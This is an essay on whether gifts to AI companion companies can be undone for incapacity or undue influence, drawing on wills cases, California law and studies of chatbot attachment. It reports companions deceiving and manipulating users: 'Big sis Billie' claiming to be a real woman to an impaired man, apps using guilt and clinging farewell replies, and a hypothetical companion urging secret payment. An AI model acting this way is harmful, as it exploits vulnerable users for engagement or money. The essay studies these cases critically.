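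The belief need not come from illness, either. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review why healthy people see minds in machines. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move about a screen described them as chasing and fearing one another. Language is a much stronger cue than movement, since until recently only people could hold a conversation. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They think this impression may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer. If they are right, normal mental processes may mislead a giver about her companion.

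"He loves me" is harder to classify. If the giver means that the chatbot speaks lovingly and remembers her birthday, she may be right. If she means that it has feelings for her, her belief is as uncertain as the belief that it is conscious, and probably less likely to be true, because a conscious system might feel something quite different from what it writes. If she means that it thinks about her while the app is closed, an engineer could check whether the software does this. A mistake about that would ordinarily be ignorance, but it would start to look like a delusion if she still believed it after a patient explanation and could give no reason. A sane but mistaken belief may still matter if somebody planted it, but then the complaint is about deception rather than mental capacity.

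Even if the giver held a false belief, that belief may not have caused the gift. A widower who wrongly believes his digital companion has feelings might pay to keep it running because their conversations got him through the year after his wife's death. He might still pay if an expert convinced him that it felt nothing.

### How a court treated feminism as madness

Louisa Strittmater, of Bloomfield, New Jersey, joined the National Woman's Party in 1925 and volunteered in its New York office from 1939 to 1941. The party was campaigning for an Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution. She talked about leaving the party her estate, which was worth about $15,000, and in October 1944 she made a will that did so. She died that December. According to Quimbee's *In re Strittmater's Estate*, her only surviving relatives were cousins she rarely saw.

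After a challenge to Strittmater's will, the judge, John Bigelow, overturned it on the ground of insanity and blamed the gift on "her insane delusions about the male." New Jersey's highest court adopted his reasons in a single sentence, by ten votes to two, in *In Re the Estate of Strittmater* (1947).

There was some evidence that Strittmater was ill. She had written vicious notes about parents she had once adored, and she had killed a pet kitten. Her doctor, a general practitioner and the only medical witness, thought she had a paranoid split personality. But the court still had to connect the illness to the gift, and it did so poorly. Bigelow dated the illness to about 1936 and noted that she had already belonged to the party for eleven years by then, but dismissed those years because nothing showed she had taken much interest in it. Someone who joins a cause and later works for it without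 pay has a fairly ordinary reason to leave it money.

*Champion Man-Hater of All Time* (Zier, 2021) draws on archives to place the ruling within a post-war culture that tended to regard feminist criticism as crazy. The press was no kinder to her, and one article, *Court Sets Aside Will Typifying Spinster's Hatred of Men* (Utah Digital Newspapers), reported that she kept gold coins in her basement because she could not find a bank run by a woman.

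Pearson also held hostile false beliefs about her own granddaughters, yet her gift to a children's hospital stood. The law and the medical evidence differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the recipient's popularity decided either case. But it suggests that an examiner can check their judgment of a gift to a digital mind by imagining the same medical records and family with a cathedral as the recipient. If that gift would stand, the examiner should be able to identify something other than the chatbot that makes the real gift different.

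### Delusions that do involve chatbots

Some chatbot users have become delusional. Pierre and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants. Doctors treated her in hospital with antipsychotic medication and the delusion went away, though it returned months later. If she had sent the developer $10,000 to release her brother, a court could have found a disorder, a false belief and a direct connection between that belief and the gift.

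James's case is less certain. He bought a computer to free a "digital God" from ChatGPT and now calls the episode a delusion. An English court might agree that it was one. In California, a challenger would also have to show that he had a mental health disorder when he spent the money, and a few weeks of strange conversations might not prove that.

Such episodes seem to be rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or around 560,000 of its 800 million users. Because the rate is so low, an examiner can infer very little about whether a particular giver was ill from their chatbot use, even if it was heavy. The estimate is based on messages rather than medical examinations, and it does not show how many of those people were already ill. In *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, Browning (2026) mentions a pending lawsuit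 over ChatGPT's alleged role in encouraging a Connecticut man, who was already mentally ill, to kill his mother and himself.

Chatbots create a problem for the rule that slight evidence defeats a claim of delusion. California's judges developed the rule when people with strange beliefs usually had to find support for them in the world, but a chatbot can supply support on request. If James asked ChatGPT whether it was a trapped god and it said yes, he had evidence of a sort. A court that accepted such answers at face value would uphold almost any gift that a chatbot had talked someone into. It would do better to ask whether the giver could still judge the source. It could consider whether she tested what the chatbot told her or asked anyone else, and how she responded if a friend showed her the same chatbot agreeing to the opposite. Dated chat logs can help a court answer this, and may show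 whether she held the belief on the day of the gift.

### An impaired man and a chatbot that claimed to be real

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, had suffered cognitive problems and occasional confusion since a stroke eight years earlier. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and set off for New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot he believed was a young woman. Meta had created it with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. Browning recounts that the chatbot had repeatedly told him it was real, invited him to its apartment and given him an address. Wongbandue fell while trying to catch a train and died from his injuries three days later.

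Wongbandue did not make a gift, but suppose he had sent Billie $20,000 for the rent. His belief that a human woman was waiting for him was plainly false, unlike a belief that a chatbot may have experiences. The insane-delusion rule would still fit him badly, because he had a reason to believe it after Billie told him so. Many healthy people have believed the same about strangers online.

The ordinary tests of capacity suit his situation better. If the stroke had left him unable to understand an on-screen notice that he was talking to an AI, remember it an hour later, or weigh it against the chatbot's assurances, he lacked capacity under the 2005 Act, whatever he believed about machines. The size of the payment would matter too, since giving $20 for a taxi requires much less understanding than giving $20,000. If he could have understood the truth had someone explained it, he may have had capacity,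 and the stronger objection would be that the chatbot deceived him.

### What a finding on capacity leaves open

A finding of capacity establishes only that the giver was able to make the decision. Somebody may still have pressured or deceived her, as people who give in to pressure usually have capacity. The medical evidence can help the court decide whether this happened, because a giver who only just passes the capacity test may be easier to influence.

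A finding of incapacity does not show that the developer or the chatbot did anything wrong, since the giver might have signed the same document for anyone. In England, the finding may not determine what happens to the money either. Nourse held the gift in *Re Beaney* void, but the High Court noted in the Blythe case that the law is unsettled on whether such lifetime gifts are void or only voidable. The recipient of a void gift never owned the money, but if the gift is voidable, the giver's executor could lose the right to recover the money by approving the gift, or by waiting so long that returning it would cause the recipient irreversible harm.

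## Testing for undue influence

A court that suspects undue influence asks how the giver came to want to make the gift. Lord Eldon put the question that way in *Huguenin v Baseley* in 1807, and English judges still quote him.

Undue influence can be actual or presumed. To prove actual undue influence, a challenger needs evidence of what someone did to the giver, such as bullying her or making unlawful threats. Presumed undue influence needs no such evidence, because the court may infer it from the relationship and the gift. Most disputes over AI companions would probably be of the presumed kind, because attachment grows gradually and there may be no single threatening message.

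### How the presumption works in England

The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals involving wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls used the appeals to restate the doctrine from first principles, and *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) still counts the case among the most prominent authorities.

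Nicholls explained that a person who trusts someone to look after her affairs may go along with whatever that person proposes, without any open persuasion. He declined to list every relationship in which this can happen. Trust, reliance, dependence, vulnerability and domination can each matter, depending on the facts. He was writing about relationships between people, but a woman who asks a chatbot every evening what to do about her pension fits his description of reliance quite well.

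The presumption arises once the challenger proves that the giver trusted the other party, or came under their influence, and that the relationship does not readily explain the gift. Nicholls thought it would be absurd to treat every child's Christmas present to a parent as suspect. He took his test from *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), in which Lord Justice Lindley asked whether a gift was too large to account for by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. The explanation has to be stronger when the gift does the giver more harm.

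In some relationships, the challenger does not have to prove that the giver trusted the recipient. Judges presume that parents have influence over their children, solicitors over their clients and doctors over their patients. The recipient cannot dispute the influence, but he can still show that he did not abuse it. *Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) adds religious advisers and their followers. Husbands and wives are not included, because it is not strange for a wife to make a large gift to her husband out of affection.

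Lawyers could compare an AI companion either with marriage or with the relationships on the list. A user who calls her companion her husband seems to invite the comparison with marriage. But in the relationships on the list, nobody expects the weaker party to make large gifts, and that describes a customer and a software company better than it describes a couple. Until a court decides which comparison applies, a challenger will have to prove that the relationship was one of trust, most likely from the chat logs.

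In English law, the presumption of undue influence applies only to lifetime gifts. Someone who challenges a will has to prove actual coercion, so a developer could keep a legacy more easily than the same sum given a year before the donor's death.

### How the presumption works in the United States

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Property, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute publishes. Under comment f to section 8.3, quoted in Mondaq's *Issues in Trust Estate Litigation*, a confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances together raise a presumption of undue influence. The presumption applies to wills and trusts as well as lifetime gifts. The American Law Institute reports that the Idaho Supreme Court adopted the comment in *Gestner v. Divine* in 2022.

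A challenger who cannot raise the presumption can still use circumstantial evidence. Under comment e, which Greenleaf Trust (2023) summarises, the challenger tries to show that the giver was susceptible to undue influence, that the alleged wrongdoer had the opportunity and disposition to exert it, and that the gift appears to result from it.

States disagree about what the presumption does. Under the Restatement, the recipient only has to produce some evidence that the gift was free, and the challenger must still persuade the court that it was not. Most states require the recipient to persuade the court that the gift was free, as the law professors David Horton and Reid Weisbord explain in *The New Undue Influence*, an ACTEC podcast for estate lawyers. California is one of these states, but its judge-made presumption also requires that the person accused took an active part in getting the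 document prepared or signed and stands to benefit unduly, according to the decisions that Alexi quotes.

The disagreement matters when there is little evidence. If a companion company has lost the chat logs through no fault of its own, and the remaining evidence is evenly balanced, the company would keep the money under the Restatement but lose it in most states. English law is closer to the Restatement, since Nicholls described the presumption as a tool for drawing inferences and left the overall burden of proof with the person challenging the gift.

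A recipient usually tries to rebut the presumption by showing that the giver had independent advice. Nicholls warned that this may not be enough, because someone can fully understand a gift and still be under another person's influence when she makes it. In *Pesticcio v Huet* (2004), the giver's own solicitor had advised him, and the recipient stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. She still lost her appeal, according to Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*.

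### A sisterhood that restricted outside advice

*Allcard v Skinner* is the closest old case to a gift from someone devoted to a cause. In 1868 a London vicar introduced a Miss Allcard, who had recently inherited money from her father, to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood that did charitable work. She joined in 1870, took a vow of poverty and accepted a rule of obedience that barred members from seeking outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent. From 1871 she gave the Mother Superior large sums of money and railway stock. She said several times that she wanted to leave, and the Mother Superior told her she was bound for life. She left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued for the return of £10,171.

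Mr Justice Kekewich, who heard the case first, rejected Miss Allcard's claim. He thought she had known what she was joining, and her brother, a barrister, had advised her early on. The Court of Appeal considered only two transfers of stock from 1874. When she made them, she was not free to ask anyone outside for advice, so the court presumed undue influence, and the Mother Superior could not rebut the presumption. The judges found that nobody had put excessive pressure on Miss Allcard and that the Mother Superior had not used the money for herself. Miss Allcard still lost, because she had waited six years after leaving the sisterhood before asking for her property back.

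Allen criticises Kekewich for giving too much weight to the start of the relationship. The same mistake would be easy to make with a companion. Someone may sign up as a sceptic at 60 and be thoroughly dependent by 64, so her state of mind when she downloaded the app is weak evidence of whether a transfer she made at 64 was voluntary.

In Miss Allcard's appeal, Lord Justice Bowen said that people under the strongest religious feeling are "perfectly free to act upon it" when they dispose of their property. But he objected to the recipient profiting from that influence unless the giver had been free to consult outsiders. Under his approach, a person could give her savings to digital minds because she cares passionately about their welfare. If she gave them to a company whose companion she consulted about everything, the company would have to show that she had a real chance to consult somebody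 else.

Lindley noticed that the vow of poverty did not require Miss Allcard to give her property to the sisterhood. She could have given it to the poor directly. An examiner might similarly ask someone who says she wants to help digital minds in general why she has only considered paying the maker of her own companion. She may have a good answer, since people often give to whoever they happen to encounter, but it would help to show how far the relationship shaped the gift.

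Australian judges have applied *Allcard* even to recipients who tried to talk the giver out of the gift. In *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna* (2002), as Allen recounts, a follower of Hare Krishna gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a community. They had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching about giving. The judge saw no sign of exploitation but still found undue influence, largely because the gift was so large and improvident. A court might therefore find undue influence even if a developer's chatbot had once told the user to keep her money.

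Allen counts six Australian decisions on religious influence since 2000, and three English cases since 1900 that judges decided on the merits. The challenger won all nine. People with weak cases may not sue, so this record probably overstates a challenger's chances, but recipients who inspire devotion still seem to find it very hard to rebut the presumption of undue influence. Allen complains that the courts pay too little attention to the giver's own earlier acceptance of the faith. If judges treated gifts to digital minds the same way, they could cancel many gifts that people had made freely.

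### Four sets of gifts to one church

Elizabeth Dovydenas, an heir to the Dayton-Hudson retail fortune, was worth about $19 million when she became involved with The Bible Speaks, a church in Lenox, Massachusetts. Between December 1984 and December 1985 she gave it almost $6.6 million. After her family brought in counsellors, she lost faith in the pastor, Carl Stevens, and sued. A bankruptcy court ordered the church to return the whole sum, and a district court agreed. The First Circuit, in *In Re the Bible Speaks* (1989), considered each gift separately and reached different answers.

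| Gift | Circumstances | Result of the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,031, December 1984 | Her own idea. Her husband opposed it and her family's investment company suggested alternatives | Church keeps it |
| $5,000,325, May 1985 | She gave early because of false statements, and hid the gift from her family on the pastor's instructions | Church returns it |
| $80,000 in cheques, July to November 1985 | No evidence | Church keeps it |
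| $500,000, December 1985 | A church employee prompted it while her husband was abroad and persuaded her to give anonymously | Church returns it |

The judges accepted that Dovydenas and Stevens had a confidential relationship, because the two were in close contact, she often sought his advice and he knew well that she depended on him. But the judges did not rely on a presumption of undue influence. Trust and opportunity were not enough to prove it, and general talk about the great works her gifts would do was too vague to count as proof.

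Dovydenas had believed that her first gift would cure the migraines of Stevens's fiancée, Barbara Baum. The migraines continued, but Stevens, Baum and a friend told Dovydenas they had stopped, and she came to think that her money could change history. In April 1985 Baum told her that Romania had detained one of the church's pastors and was probably torturing him. Dovydenas brought forward a planned gift of $5 million to save him, and Stevens encouraged her, although he knew that the pastor was already free. The friend then dictated a letter for her to write, stating that nobody at the church had known about the gift. The church denied nearly all of this, but the trial judge did not believe its witnesses.

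The church also argued that the First Amendment protected gifts with a religious motive. The judges replied that they had examined only worldly matters, such as whether the pastor was in custody, and had not asked whether God had spoken to the donor. A court could treat gifts to digital minds the same way. Without deciding whether a companion has feelings, the court could find that nobody had been about to delete it.

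An English court might have set aside the $1 million gift. Dovydenas had previously given an average of about $10,000 a year to charity, so a gift a hundred times larger to the church of a man whose advice she relied on would probably have called for an explanation. The church could have pointed out that her husband had argued against the gift and she had rejected his arguments. Miss Allcard, by contrast, had not been free to seek such advice.

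The court let the $80,000 in gifts stand only because Dovydenas offered no evidence about how she came to write those cheques. An examiner reviewing many payments to a companion company should not assume that proof about one payment covers the rest.

### California's four factors applied to a companion

Section 15610.70 of California's Welfare and Institutions Code defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*). Courts must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the equity of the result. According to Quinn and Heisler's *Undue Influence* (2019), a judge need not find all four factors, and none automatically outweighs the others.

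Suppose a 71-year-old widower in Fresno has $90,000 in savings and gives $60,000 of it to the company that runs Iris, his AI companion. He already pays $20 a month for Iris.

Vulnerability includes illness, isolation, emotional distress and dependency. The widower's grief and isolation count, though many lonely people manage their money well. It also matters whether the influencer knew of the weakness or should have known. A person who befriended him might plausibly deny knowing, but he has probably told Iris all about it, including the funeral and the son who never rings. It is harder to say whether a company knows what is on its servers, but if this one used those conversations to personalise Iris's replies, it could hardly argue that it had no means of knowing.

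Evidence of apparent authority includes, but is not limited to, being a fiduciary, relative, carer, doctor, lawyer, spiritual adviser or expert. Iris has little authority of this kind if the widower only ever treated it as a girlfriend. It has more if he also asked it about his taxes and blood-pressure readings and found the answers reliable. A man who has learned to trust a chatbot about his medication may believe it when it says the company will close without his help, even though it may have no information about the company's finances.

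The statute's tactics include controlling someone's contacts, information or sleep, using affection or intimidation, and starting changes to property in haste or in secret. Affection is an awkward item on this list. Robins Kaplan's *After centuries of courtroom battles, states breathe new life into undue influence* recounts how, in 1617, Francis Bacon struck down the will of George Lydiatt, an 80-year-old man won over by a married woman's "pretence of love". Once she had the will, she neglected him and left him in a filthy bed until three in the afternoon.

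The widower pays for Iris to be affectionate every day, so its affection alone cannot show whether the gift was extracted or freely given. A change in its tone around the time of the gift would be better evidence. The examiner could also search the logs for the first mention of money and see who raised it. If Iris's messages turned cold when he hesitated, or urged him at two in the morning to pay before his son found out, that would count heavily against the company. Courts seldom get evidence this good when the influencer is human, because most of the influence leaves no transcript.

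The equity of the result covers the harm to the giver, any break with his earlier plans, the value of what he received, and whether the gift suits the length and nature of the relationship. The widower has $30,000 left, and his $60,000 would have paid for 250 years of Iris. If he had always told his son that the savings were for a care home, the sudden reversal is suspicious. The gift is much less suspicious if he had been giving to AI welfare groups for years. A judge who finds the whole relationship ridiculous could easily misjudge whether the gift suits it, because no gift would seem suitable to that judge. The statute offers some protection, since an inequitable result is not enough on its own to prove undue influence.

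### Whether an AI can be the influencer

Section 15610.70 refers to persuasion that causes "another person" to act, which seems to imply that the influencer is also a person. Iris is not a legal person and may have no intentions. The company could argue that nobody influenced the widower, because software cannot commit undue influence and no employee wrote to him.

Paterson and Bant (2026) describe the same difficulty in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*. They write that judges have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas AI companions pursue purposes that humans have defined, without understanding them. They also state flatly that AI is not sentient, which no one can currently establish. The legal difficulty would remain even if a companion were sentient, because it would still not be a legal person. But if humans defined Iris's purposes,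 the court can ask whether getting money out of customers was one of them.

In England, a challenger can raise a presumption of undue influence by proving trust and an unexplained gift, without showing that anybody meant harm. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), available on BAILII, Sir Martin Nourse quoted a remark from *Allcard* that the court's intervention does not depend on the recipient having committed a wrongful act. The influencer also need not be the recipient. In *Etridge*, the wives accused their husbands, while the banks held the security. Someone who paid nothing for a gift generally cannot keep it on the ground that a third party did the influencing.

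The American Restatement is harder to apply, because comment e refers to a wrongdoer with a disposition to exert undue influence. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that present AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, and warn that rules which depend on intention might then shield the use of AI from liability. To avoid such problems generally, they propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what is reasonable. They would apply these standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs, because they do not regard the programs themselves as the responsible actors. In the widower's case, a court would ask whether a reasonable company would have let its companion discuss gifts to the company with a grieving customer.

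Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also hold humans responsible, but they keep the concept of intent. They argue that courts routinely infer intent from conduct and impute it to others, as when a company answers for its employees, so legal intent has never been just a description of someone's inner state. On their view, if Iris kept returning to the subject of money and adapted to each refusal, a court might treat the conduct as intentional for this purpose and attribute it to the company.

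The choice between these approaches could affect the penalty. California allows double damages against a person who commits undue influence in bad faith, as ACTEC explains. The widower might recover his $60,000 under an objective standard, but he would probably need some form of attributed intent to get $120,000.

In *The Bible Speaks*, an employee's influence was attributed to the church she worked for. The church had to return the $500,000 gift that Kathleen Hill had prompted, even though she had told Dovydenas to give it in a way that Stevens would never discover. If an organisation can lose a gift because of an employee's secret efforts, it would be odd if it could keep the gift by using software in her place.

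In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that the way a system talks to its users can create a fiduciary duty for the company that deployed it. An earlier proposal by Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", never gained acceptance in law. Marks thinks it failed because users do not delegate much to a platform or trust it in the way fiduciary law requires. But companies now market AI systems as therapists, advisers and companions, and so cultivate that trust.

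Under his proposal, a court would look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation, and how people relied on it. The company's duty of loyalty would forbid it from self-dealing and from exploiting emotional reliance, and the company could not disclaim that duty in its standard terms of service.

Whether the law already treats a relationship as fiduciary would matter a great deal for gifts. Horton and Weisbord explain that if it does, a challenger only has to prove suspicious circumstances. Otherwise, the challenger must reconstruct the relationship in detail, often after one party has died.

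Marks's argument is strongest for systems that a company sells as therapists or financial advisers. It is weaker for a companion like Iris, because friends and lovers are not usually fiduciaries and may accept presents. The First Circuit noted that in Massachusetts a fiduciary relationship involves giving up control of one's finances, or a comparable degree of authority or reliance. Marks allows for such differences by describing a spectrum from systems marketed in traditional fiduciary roles to those to which users attribute an authority the system never claimed. For most companions, a challenger would probably do better to prove an ordinary confidential relationship, which requires less.

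When a company deploys a companion and keeps the gift, then, the sensible course is to treat the AI's messages as the influence and the company as the party that answers for it. Other arrangements are harder:

- A nephew writes the companion's instructions so that it keeps praising him, and his aunt leaves him her house. He is the influencer, and the company has merely supplied the tool.
- A companion urges its user to give to an unconnected charity for digital minds. The charity may be innocent, but it would probably have to return the gift if the court found undue influence.
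- Someone runs a freely downloadable model on her own computer, with a personality that she wrote herself. There may be no other party to blame, and a court would have trouble calling the result anyone's influence but her own.

### How courts decide these cases

Scholars have long complained that the doctrine of undue influence lets judges and juries rewrite wills they disapprove of. Spivack (2010), in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, argues that it keeps inheritances within families, or at least within relationships that fit social norms. Earlier critics made similar points, including Jeffrey Sherman, who wrote about gay testators in 1981. Wills that leave money to AI companions would be obvious candidates for such rewriting.

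Spivack tests her argument on a difficult case. Rose Lakatosh, an elderly woman who lived alone and saw little of her family, met Roger Jacobs in 1988. He visited her at least once a day and drove her to appointments. She gave him power of attorney, and his second cousin drafted her will, which left Jacobs all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. He also transferred more than $128,000 of her money to himself and a girlfriend, and by 1990 Lakatosh was living in squalor. After her death a Pennsylvania court refused to uphold the will.

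Spivack replies that the doctrine did nothing for Lakatosh while she was alive, that it enriched relatives who had abandoned her, and that the court could have rejected the will on other grounds. Lakatosh had called Jacobs an "angel of mercy", but his use of the power of attorney makes Spivack's conclusion hard to accept. Her point about the relatives is still fair, and it applies equally to a woman whose digital companion talked to her every day and whose nephew appeared only when the will was read.

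Horton and Weisbord examined 6,817 probate and trust matters from Alameda and San Francisco counties in California and found 175 undue influence cases. Of these, 121 settled and only nine reached a verdict. The alleged wrongdoer won all eight cases that a judge decided without a jury. According to a Jotwell review of a draft of the study, only one challenger won at trial.

California courts have to approve most settlements of this kind, so Horton and Weisbord could read the terms of 57 of them. On average, challengers received 31.5% of what they would have won at trial for traditional claims, and 51.9% for claims that used the state's newer laws on elder abuse, special presumptions or double damages. Challengers from the giver's own family did no better than other challengers, which is evidence against the older criticism.

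This is encouraging for unconventional recipients but weak evidence about chatbots. It comes mostly from a few dozen settlements in two socially liberal counties, and a San Francisco judge with no prejudice against an unmarried partner may still find a gift to Iris absurd.

The challengers' eight losses before judges suggest that courts may more often uphold a gift obtained through undue influence than cancel a voluntary one, although challengers with strong cases may settle before trial. Settlements carry the opposite risk, because a company might pay to avoid a trial even if the giver had known exactly what he was doing. At the average rate for traditional claims, a company that had received $60,000 would pay the challengers about $19,000.

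## Weighing emotional attachment to an AI companion

If the widower in Fresno tells a judge that he gave Iris's company $60,000 because he loves Iris, that should not count against him. People mostly give to those they love, and if love made gifts involuntary, courts would have to cancel most wills.

The strength of the giver's love does not in itself affect whether a gift was voluntary. A man who could not bear to lose his wife may leave her everything, and a court would treat his devotion as a good reason. The gift would stand even if she had stopped loving him years ago, so the possibility that Iris feels nothing for the widower can't be decisive.

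A challenger therefore has to prove more than attachment. For example, the challenger might show that somebody who stood to gain used the attachment to get the money, as Francis Bacon thought had happened to George Lydiatt, or that the giver had become so dependent that he could no longer seriously consider saying no.

In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Columbia law professor Clare Huntington argues that the need to form close relationships makes people vulnerable to abuse, and that the law often has to correct an imbalance of power within those relationships. With an AI companion, the imbalance is between the user and the company, which decides how the companion behaves, holds the user's most intimate disclosures and usually wants to make money from the relationship. But Huntington does not treat attachment as a harm. She thinks the law should support good relationships between people and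 their AI companions, as family law does for relationships between people. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, an article about her work, suggests that regulators ask whether users can detach from a system. A judge could ask the same about an individual giver.

### How attached people become

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, surveyed 101 Replika users found through Reddit forums. On average, these users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only a close family member scored higher. They then asked another 120 users to imagine losing various things forever and to rate how much they would mourn each one. On a 100-point scale, users gave their Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika, but to mourn the app less.

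These users were enthusiasts, and Replika's chief executive helped to post the second survey, so the figures probably overstate the typical user's attachment. This matters less here because people who make large gifts to a companion are probably enthusiasts too. The comparison with pets also supports the giver's capacity, since courts do not regard grief for a dog as a sign of incapacity and these users expected to grieve less for Replika than for a pet.

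In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) separates two motives that tend to be lumped together as "attachment". People seek comfort from a companion when they are upset, and they also want to look after it when it seems upset. The second motive is closer to the motive for a gift. Dogs also make people want to look after them, but an AI companion can write that it is afraid of being deleted.

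*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who had realised that the companion's existence depended on their conversations. The user wanted to know how "she" could go on if they were ever unable to talk to her. Somebody with that worry might sensibly leave money for her upkeep, much as a dog owner would for a dog. The gift would be more suspicious if the companion had kept raising the subject. This user's case is mixed. The worry seems to have come from the user's own reflection, but the Replika had also said that it would be alone.

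### When a company changes or retires a companion

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, though they were under 1% of the total. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, so people who loved their Replikas could still be angry with the company. In March the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

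The researchers then ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, who imagined that an update had made their companion cold towards them. These users rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, or 39 if the company also offered to restore the old companion. Users who imagined an update that changed nothing rated theirs at 8. These are predictions about an imaginary event, but they suggest that a company could cause considerable grief with an update and then charge to relieve it.

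Something similar happened with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users found unusually warm. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash, and ended API access to it in February 2026. Users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", and those on the free plan who missed GPT-4o had a reason to start paying.

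Emotional attachment explains only part of this protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports signs of a personal bond in about 27% of 1,482 posts about the change. About 13%, with some overlap, came from people who relied on the model for practical things such as work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers about 57,000 posts, of which some 15% described experiences with GPT-4o and nearly 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. A person who gives money to a campaign to preserve an old model may therefore be acting on a political view.

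In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) analysed posts from five Reddit communities to study how people cope with such endings. Grief tended to be most intense among users who saw their companion as most human. People who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure, while people who thought the change was reversible could get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. Reddit posts can't establish what caused these differences. Still, a giver who believes that one more payment might bring the old Lucas back seems at greater risk than one who has accepted that he is gone.

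People can grieve for an AI companion without being deluded about what it is. When the companion app Soulmate closed, the researcher Jaime Banks spoke to dozens of its users. Scientific American reports that many were grieving deeply but told her they knew the chatbot was not a real person.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) provide the best evidence that companies use attachment for their own ends, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye, and they collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users'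 wellbeing, never used one, so a companion can evidently work without them.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming that leaving would hurt the companion and, in role-play, physically stopping the user from going.

To test whether the tactics worked, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and the participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

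| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average messages the user then sent | Average seconds the user stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hinted that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretended to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complained that it had not had an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Said the user was leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Said it existed only for the user and needed them | 0.93 | 42 |

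Every tactic kept people longer than the polite goodbye. The hint worked because it made people curious, and some of the extra messages in all five groups came from people who were angry and wrote back to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why anyone stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that about three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving, and that many were just being polite.

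These findings are reassuring about gifts in some ways. The needy plea "I exist solely for you, remember?" was among the least effective, though it sounds the most likely to extract money, and the average user left within two minutes whatever the companion wrote. In a separate experiment with 1,137 adults, those who read the needy message were much more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral one (70 against 46 on a 100-point scale). The hint about one more thing, which was the most effective tactic, had no such effect, though people recognised it as manipulative when asked. Users hardly resented it, so a court should not infer much from the fact that a giver never complained.

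But the people in these experiments had known the companion for only 15 minutes. De Freitas predicts that displays of distress will work better on users who are already attached, because leaving would mean losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. If he is right, the experiments understate the effect of a needy message on a woman who has talked to her companion every night for three years. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction yet.

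### Wanting more and benefiting from it

Gratitude is a good reason for a gift, and a giver whose companion has made her life better has an obvious reason to be grateful. A giver who keeps wanting more of a companion that does her no good looks more like a gambler. Researchers have tried to distinguish these two kinds of attachment.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same AI model. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that its behavior ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

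At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4. Yet the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average over the month, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People became most attached to the moderately warm version, and the most intense one put them off. The warmer versions did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

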